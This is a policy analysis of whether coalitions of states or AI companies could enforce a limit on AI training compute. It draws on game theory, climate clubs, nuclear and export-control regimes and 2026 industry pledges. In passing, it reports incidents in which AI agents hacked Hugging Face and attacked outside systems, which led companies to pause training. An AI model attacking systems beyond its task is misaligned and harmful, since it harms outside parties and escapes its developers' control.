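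A coordination game also requires that the state that breaches the limit suffer the disaster along with the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes two governments that agree to pause and then each choose whether to keep the agreement or secretly advance. To score each outcome, the model multiplies its value if things go well by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracts costs.

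Suppose mutual restraint is worth 50 to a government and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a successful secret advance is worth 100. Ignoring costs, restraint has an expected value of 49. The government does better by cheating unless it thinks cheating carries more than a 51% risk of catastrophe. If it puts the risk at 20%, it expects 80 from cheating. Two governments with the same interests may therefore behave differently because they disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is.

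*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing may ruin both. The argument is most convincing for governments that already expect a race to end badly. Other governments would need a different reason to comply, such as a high chance that violations would be caught in time.

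In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a late breakout can't be undone, so the threat to resume training does little to deter a government that expects to finish first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes agreements more stable by preventing a cheat from building a large lead. It also warns that when an agreement relies on restrictions built into chips, a state that had secretly prepared to disable its own could race ahead while its rival was still working out how to do the same.

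### Climate clubs

The ten-state example needed a penalty above 7. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) estimated how large a penalty a climate treaty would need. Members of the proposed club would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and looked for coalitions that no group of regions would want to change.

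| Agreed carbon price, per ton of CO2 | With no tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | Nobody joins | 3% is enough to obtain all the potential gains |
| $50 | Nobody joins | 5% obtains nearly all of them |
| $100 | Nobody joins | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $25, with all the other high-income countries in the club, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if members charged outsiders no tariff. If members charged a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside, because it would escape the tariff and collect it from outsiders.

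A stricter target can achieve less than a looser one. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower when the club demands $100 than when it demands $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than meet the higher price. A very low compute limit could drive states away in the same way.

Nordhaus's tariff is a credible penalty because it benefits the countries that impose it, at least while it stays small. Most sanctions hurt both sides, and so does refusing to sell chips, which deprives the coalition's own companies of customers. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. China's limits on rare-earth exports suggest that a compute coalition couldn't make the same assumption.

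Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. An alternative is to reward members, which *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* finds sustains coalitions of similar size to sanctions. Rewards leave the countries better off in total, while sanctions cut emissions more.

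A club can also require less of some countries than of others. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, proposes a second tier whose members must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their own carbon prices, because second-tier prices must then rise too. In Iverson's model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination. A compute coalition might similarly require states with no frontier developers only to register their chips and not resell them.

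### Four agreements and their outsiders

A coalition needs a credible penalty, but its members must also act together and be able to detect breaches, and outsiders must lack a good substitute for whatever the members withhold. Four agreements have tested these conditions.

| Agreement | Dates | What members withheld | Main outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | In force since 1989 | Trade in ozone-depleting chemicals and some products that contain them | At first South Korea, India and China |
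| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1970 and 1975 | Nuclear fuel and equipment, unless the buyer accepts inspections | India, Pakistan, Israel, later North Korea |
| COCOM | 1950–1994 | Weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology | The Soviet bloc and China |
| Oil price cap | Since December 2022 | Shipping, insurance and finance for Russian oil sold above a set price | Russia; India and China as buyers |

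### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. It originally required members to halve their use and production of five CFCs by 1998. Members later agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

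*Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the rules on outsiders, required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Members later had to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt from these bans if it proved that it kept to the same limits, so the bans penalized a country's conduct rather than its failure to sign.

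The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes South Korea as perhaps the most important country that the trade rules helped bring into the treaty. Korean factories made 36% of the CFCs the country used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. But it also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened a future ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992.

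Members never imposed that ban. In 1993, an expert panel found that some CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace, and that testing for the others would cost more than it was worth. By then, the threat of the ban may already have helped persuade South Korea to join, even though members could not have enforced it.

The trade rules weren't enough to persuade India and China to join. The two countries had nearly 40% of the world's population and expected to need many more refrigerators, and both said they would join only with adequate financial help. Members set up a fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and added $80 million to cover those two countries. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply.

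Membership of the Montreal Protocol then grew quickly. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains that each new member increased the pressure on countries that had not joined, and the OECD says this was because the markets still open to them kept shrinking. By 1993, world production and use of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had fallen by about 60%. The protocol had 163 members by 1997 and became universal in 2009.

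The penalty was credible, but it worked alongside money and extra time, and the OECD considers their effects impossible to separate. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* also credits technical advice, which made compliance cheaper. Breaches were harder to detect, and a black market in CFCs grew in the 1990s. The ozone layer could tolerate some smuggling because the damage depended on the total amount released, but a compute limit has no such margin if a single training run can defeat it.

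Substitutes helped the CFC treaty but undermine a limit on training compute. CFCs turned out to be easier and cheaper to replace than industry had predicted, so members could obey the treaty at little cost. The nearest substitute for training compute is a better algorithm, which lets developers who obey the limit build more capable models but does the same for anyone the limit was meant to hold back.

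### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to build such weapons and to accept international inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

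In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven supplier countries began to negotiate common export rules. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, Cold War rivals that both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping others from getting dangerous AI.

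The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments and decides by consensus. Under guidelines in place since 1992, members should sell reactors and fuel to countries other than the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty only if the buyer puts all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. The guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. India had stayed outside the treaty for nearly 40 years and still obtained much of what membership offered, which undermined the credibility of the penalty for staying out.

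Outsiders also found other suppliers. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later bought parts from companies in several countries and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Advanced chip factories are much harder to copy than centrifuges, but the finished chips are small and easy to smuggle.

North Korea's exit is the clearest case of a member leaving to do what the agreement forbade:

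1. It joined in 1985 but didn't allow full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples.
2. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect.
3. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium.
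4. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, claiming that only one day of the old notice period remained.
5. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later.

Other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty saw North Korea's breach and had almost four years between its withdrawal and its first nuclear test. They failed to stop it because nobody was willing to use enough force, and because China and South Korea, among others, feared the consequences of a North Korean collapse. A compute coalition would have far less time, since a large training run may take only three months, the same length as the treaty's notice period for withdrawal. A state could also buy the chips legally while it was still a member.

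Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since many countries had other reasons to go without the bomb, such as American protection. But most people regard the treaty as a success even though four nuclear-armed states are outside it. They could hardly call a universal compute limit a success if four states were training above it.

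### COCOM

The United States and its allies used an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), to restrict sales of technology to communist countries. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian products with military uses. Each member enforced the lists under its own laws, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

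Today's chip controls have much in common with COCOM, including allies who disagree about how strict to be. In 1957, Britain stopped applying the extra restrictions on trade with China, and most other members followed. In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States backed down within five months. Members didn't act together when their commercial interests differed, even though they shared a military alliance and an enemy.

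COCOM was also slow to detect breaches. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could make quieter submarine propellers, but the export papers described a simpler model. COCOM learned of the sale only in 1985, from a letter by an employee of a trading company involved in the deal. The scandal became public in 1987, and the US Congress imposed sanctions on the companies in 1988, several years after the Soviets had received the machines.

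COCOM still seems to have achieved a good deal. Soviet engineers copied Western products such as IBM's System/360 computers, but they remained years behind in computing and chipmaking. Part of that gap was due to the Soviet economy rather than export controls. Members dissolved COCOM in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives members no veto over each other's sales.

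A compute coalition would have an easier job of monitoring than COCOM, which had to watch thousands of products from many industries rather than a few chokepoints in one supply chain. But its task would be harder in that members would have to limit their own training compute, while COCOM's members, like the countries behind today's chip controls, could keep using everything they refused to sell.

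### The oil price cap on Russia

In December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia capped the price of Russian crude oil carried by sea at $60 a barrel. Their companies could ship, insure or finance cargoes bound for other countries only if the buyer had paid $60 a barrel or less. The coalition wanted to reduce Russia's oil revenue while keeping the oil on the market to avoid a worldwide price shock. India and China bought much of the oil and never joined.

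The coalition's power came from shipping services. Western insurers covered about 90% of the world's ocean-going ships by tonnage, and Greek companies owned many of the tankers that carried Russian oil. In the first half of 2023, Russia's main export crude usually sold below the cap, although a European embargo also pushed its price down. In July 2023 the price rose above the $60 cap, and Russia continued to export most of its oil.

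By then, Russia and its trading partners had assembled a substitute, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance. Shipowners in coalition countries had sold them many of these ships. By 2024, the shadow fleet carried most of Russia's seaborne crude.

Breaches were hard to detect because the coalition relied on traders' own statements about the price they had paid, and sellers could hide part of that price in inflated freight charges. The United States did not sanction tanker owners for breaking the cap until October 2023, ten months after the cap began. It blacklisted more than 180 vessels in January 2025, which did more to disrupt the trade. In September 2025, members split over the price when the European Union and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 and the United States kept to $60.

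Russia still lost money under the cap because it had to buy ships and accept discounts, and every dollar it lost served the coalition's purpose. A compute limit would fail if a forbidden run went ahead, even if the limit made the run more expensive.

Cloud computing resembles ship insurance in that the coalition can withdraw the service quickly, which gives outsiders a reason to build their own. Data centres are harder to replace than tankers as long as the coalition controls the supply of new chips. But cloud companies regularly replace their older chips, and outsiders would pay well for the old ones. Unless the coalition destroyed or tracked those chips, its members could end up equipping the data centres it was trying to prevent.

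## What AI companies can enforce among themselves

Companies can act sooner than governments, because a chief executive can stop a training run without a treaty or a vote. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have said the most about slowing down, own few of the chips they use, so the companies that want a limit only partly overlap with those that could impose one on others.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

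Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the chips running at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | Whose chips |
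|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | Mostly rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 5 million | Google's |
| Meta's frontier lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly Meta's |

Any of the five companies could carry out many training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so any of them could block a limit. A group's power over other companies depends on which companies are in it.

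| Coalition | Whose runs it could stop | Who could still exceed 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own | Everyone else with enough chips |
| All five developers in the table above | Their own, and those of customers who rent from them | Chinese developers; customers of other clouds |
| The five big cloud owners | Their own, and those of anyone training on their machines | xAI, Chinese developers, customers of smaller clouds |
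| The five cloud owners, Nvidia and TSMC | The same, and eventually those of most buyers of new chips | Owners of existing chips; users of Chinese-made chips |

None of these coalitions can force a universal limit. The five cloud owners come closest for existing chips, but others own about 5.8 million (29%) of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes half a percent of those 5.8 million.

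### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A cloud company can enforce a limit on most of its customers without looking at their code. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform about 10^25 operations at 40% utilization. Even at full speed they would stay well below a limit of 10^26, so the company could rule out a breach from its billing records alone.

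The method fails for the customers that matter most. OpenAI could use its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to answer users' questions or to train a model far above the limit, and the invoice would look the same. To tell the difference, the cloud owner would need the same workload checks that rival states would need. To catch a customer who splits a training run among several clouds, competing companies would have to pool their customer records or send them to a neutral third party.

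Cloud companies also have reasons not to refuse compute to a customer. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone could carry out ten 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, so xAI could significantly limit a rival's training by refusing it this compute. But xAI would then lose the rent, and Anthropic could sue unless the contract allowed the refusal.

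A refusal would also look suspicious, because Google and xAI train models that compete with their customers' models. A customer whose run they stopped would ask whether safety was the reason. A cloud company could more easily answer that question if it applied a published threshold to every customer and to its own laboratory.

### Calls for a slowdown

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The next week, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

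Employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It asks for tools to pace AI but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which doesn't bind them, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

The share of staff who signed also varied by company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

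On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that developers must pace the development of the most advanced AI. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

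### Four pauses, one company at a time

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work in 2026, each on its own.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November to January | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model, for at least six weeks |

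The summer pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models attacked outside systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning. She writes that they seemed to be competing to look the safest without slowing enough to lose customers.

OpenAI gave the dates of its September training pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company had said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. During the pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it kept selling products, and on September 29 it presented a large range of new ones at its developer conference.

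No rival announced that it had stopped training during those twelve days. Only days earlier, Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). All the chief executives who had endorsed Amodei's essay could have joined OpenAI's pause then. Anthropic's next announced delay began in November and became public at the end of that month (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

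None of these pauses set a limit in FLOP. When Anthropic begins pretraining in January, its run can be as large as it would have been in November. The pauses show that a company will accept some delay for its own reasons, such as securing its systems or reassuring investors, but a compute limit would require it to forgo a model it believed it could train safely.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

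1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. In December the White House set a deadline of December 31 for the companies to have internal safety teams and outside auditors, and one of January 31, 2027, for minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

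None of the accord's four layers limits training compute, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train a model of any size. The signatories also aren't well placed to enforce a compute limit. They include Nvidia, which could refuse to sell chips, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which together own more than a third of the world's AI compute and rent much of it to developers.

The accord could still help with a later limit on training compute. Outside auditors with access to a company's systems could also check its training runs, if the minimum standards gave them that task. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord's text mentions that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility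 for safety.

### The companies' dilemma

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

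Company A gets more by racing than by slowing, whether company B slows (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

A promise to slow if the other does can change this, because companies make the choice repeatedly. Suppose A and B both slow, and each will go back to racing for good once it catches the other cheating. Let w be how much a company values next month's payoff compared with this month's, and d the number of months before the other notices. An honest company gets 3 every month. A cheat gets 5 for d months and 1 from then on. Over all future months, the totals are

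honest: 3 / (1 − w)

cheat: (5 − 4w^d) / (1 − w)

A company does at least as well by keeping the pledge as by breaking it when w^d is at least one half, where d is the number of months before a breach is discovered. With w at 0.9, the pledge holds if a breach is discovered within six months. That limit falls to three months with w at 0.8 and one month with w at 0.6.

The value of w depends partly on how long the companies expect the contest to last. If each month carries a 20% chance that somebody gains an unbeatable lead, w can't be above 0.8, even for a company with unlimited patience. That chance rises as AI starts to speed up AI research, so pledges between companies become harder to keep just when the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" expect to need them.

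### What a conditional pledge has to settle

Conditional pledges to slow down can fail even if every company keeps its word. If company A promises to slow down once company B has, and B promises to slow down once A has, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. They need a common starting date, or a third party that collects signed pledges and announces when enough companies have signed.

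The companies also have to agree on which of them must comply for the promise to bind the rest. If each of five developers promises to limit its training compute only if the other four do, any one of them can release the rest by refusing. If each promise requires only three others to comply, the fifth developer can keep increasing its compute while the other four limit theirs. The four might accept this for a short time if the fifth were well behind.

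The companies also need a common measure of slowing. OpenAI's September pause covered training and evaluation of its best models, while Anthropic's November delay covers pretraining of its next one. A rival that had promised to match OpenAI's pause couldn't have known whether a delay like Anthropic's would count as a match. A cap measured in FLOP would be easier to compare, but it wouldn't restrict research on algorithms.

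The pledge must also define when it takes effect and when it ends. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quotes Anthropic's June statement that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, offers a possible trigger. All frontier developers would pause certain kinds of research and development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This would require trusting tests that are becoming harder to interpret, as recent models show.

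Finally, each company has to be able to see what the others are doing. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause weeks after the incidents that led to it, which is too late for a rival whose own promise depended on the pause. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If every company had one, the evaluators could report to the other companies whether the condition their promises depended on still held, without revealing how anyone trains its models.

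### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement to produce less without considering its benefits. The European Union has a similar rule. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train smaller models, they would reduce what they offer customers, so a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", named antitrust as one of the difficulties, according to Mowshowitz.

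A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit training compute. A society of American engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions. AI companies that defended a compute limit by saying competition was making AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

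Several kinds of cooperation carry less risk. A company may decide on its own to slow down and say so publicly, although a series of announcements that looked like a private agreement would attract attention. Companies may jointly ask the government for rules, as "Pacing the Frontier" does. They may usually agree on safety standards too, and the testing and auditing in the White House Accord are closer to such standards than to a limit on output.

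Presidential approval alone doesn't exempt an agreement from competition law, but Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Until the companies have such protection, their lawyers are most likely to block the most binding pledge.

Antitrust law also protects smaller developers, who have a legitimate complaint. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown among the largest developers would consolidate their power just as others try to catch up. A compute limit doesn't affect small developers until they reach it. But if the leaders could keep selling models they had already trained above the limit, it would stop newcomers from matching them.

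### Developers outside the pledge

Even a pact that every American company kept could last only a limited time. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November passage in which he described the US companies as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by all of them would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. They could repeat it only a few times before Chinese developers caught up, unless something slowed China too.

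Whether a pledge among American companies is enough depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, American companies could not slow down for long enough by agreement among themselves.

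Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, create a different gap. Suppose one took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a customer uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve it. The total exceeds 10^26, but the cloud company sees only the customer's 2 × 10^25. Cloud companies would have to ask which model a customer started from and count its training compute too. They would still miss customers who lied and people training on their own chips.

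American developers disagree about how far to restrict open-weight models. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a summer 2026 open letter on such models. Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. American developers would achieve little by withholding their own weights, since Chinese developers also publish strong models.

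### When a government makes the pledge binding

A law changes the payoffs in the dilemma. Suppose a company that exceeds the limit pays a fine worth F with probability q. Racing while the other company slows then brings 5 − qF on average, which is less than the 3 from slowing if qF is above 2. A fine worth 5 with a 50% chance of detection is enough. With that fine, slowing is also better when the other company races, because it brings 0 while racing brings an average of 1 − 2.5, or −1.5, so each company can comply without trusting the other.

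Unlike a pledge, a law also covers companies that never agreed to it, and no company can simply withdraw. It can require cloud companies to report large runs and pool their records, and it settles the antitrust problem for whatever it orders them to do. Experts cited by Nolan in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) say the developers turned to Washington because they want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

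The US government showed in 2026 that it can act quickly against a developer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases concerned access to finished models, which everyone could see, whereas a training run above a limit would be harder to find. Nolan describes the policy as having few rules and little transparency, so companies could hardly have planned around it.

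In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and compliance wouldn't shield a company from liability for harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both conditions.

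Such a law could reach the five big cloud owners, all American, and through them many foreign customers. It couldn't reach a Chinese developer training in China on chips it already owns, so the American lead would limit how long a compulsory slowdown could last, just as it does for a voluntary one.

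## What proposed coalitions of states could enforce

A law in one country can't stop a training run in another. To limit both American and Chinese developers, states would have to reach an agreement or put pressure on each other. The most ambitious proposal is a treaty led by both superpowers, and the least ambitious starts from an existing law, the EU AI Act.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

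The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but much of its text is about chips:

1. Each member finds every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and registers it within 120 days. Large data centres can stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.
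2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
3. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They can sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment need approval from both the United States and China, because a member might build up a chip industry and then leave.
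4. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. If they can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 would take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Eight clusters of that size could do it in about three months if they trained one model together without losing efficiency. The treaty forbids linking small clusters in this way and bans research into training across scattered sites, but violations would still be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

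Members also must not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, wherever it takes place. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants this ban to still apply to people and companies that go abroad, because even a few leading researchers who moved to a non-member could help it a great deal. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a non-member to hire.

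If a state breaks the limit anyway, any member may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the member should first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must say publicly what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. The council would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors would already be at registered sites, but each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find a hidden site in the other. If it found one, it could take protective action without the council's permission.

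A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea needed to give only three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no such duty. But nobody could easily force the United States or China to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. For example, each superpower could install switches that let it permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences. Under either arrangement, if one superpower left, the other could stop it from using its old chips.

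Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China doesn't accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This coalition comes closest to forcing a universal limit. In the four-player model, U and C together could force the limit unless the factory states could manage without U's designs. In practice, other countries have roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, so the coalition would also have to persuade those countries to join or be ready to disable their clusters. The Technical Governance Team expects persuasion to work in most cases, because most countries with many chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Members would also get supervised access to the coalition's clusters.

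The plan depends above all on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues accept that this isn't true today, but expect leaders to act once they understand the risk.

Even if leaders did change their minds, the treaty would leave the world's chips in place. A government that later decided to race could start a large training run immediately, and the others would have little time to stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues judged that the extra time wasn't clearly worth the loss of useful AI services, since they are optimistic about monitoring. That is reasonable for small states, whose data centres the superpowers could disable, but much less reassuring for the superpowers themselves, because a strike on either one's data centres could start a war between nuclear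 powers.

### American allies without China

If China refused to join, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still control the best chip designs, factories and chipmaking machines. They could hold their own developers to a limit and use chip sales and cloud contracts to prevent large training runs in most other countries, though some of those countries already own enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

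A coalition that excluded China couldn't make China limit its training compute. The Technical Governance Team claims that a coalition could use chokepoints to make it "virtually impossible" for any outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, but the coalition it describes includes China. If China were outside, the same chokepoints would only slow it down.

China already has more than enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Denying it more chips could keep it from runs of around 10^28 FLOP for a while, but no government is proposing a limit that high.

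The effect of the delay depends on how soon China can replace foreign chips and machines, and on what the allies do with the time. They might use it to race. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this will tighten chip controls but is unlikely to limit its own developers.

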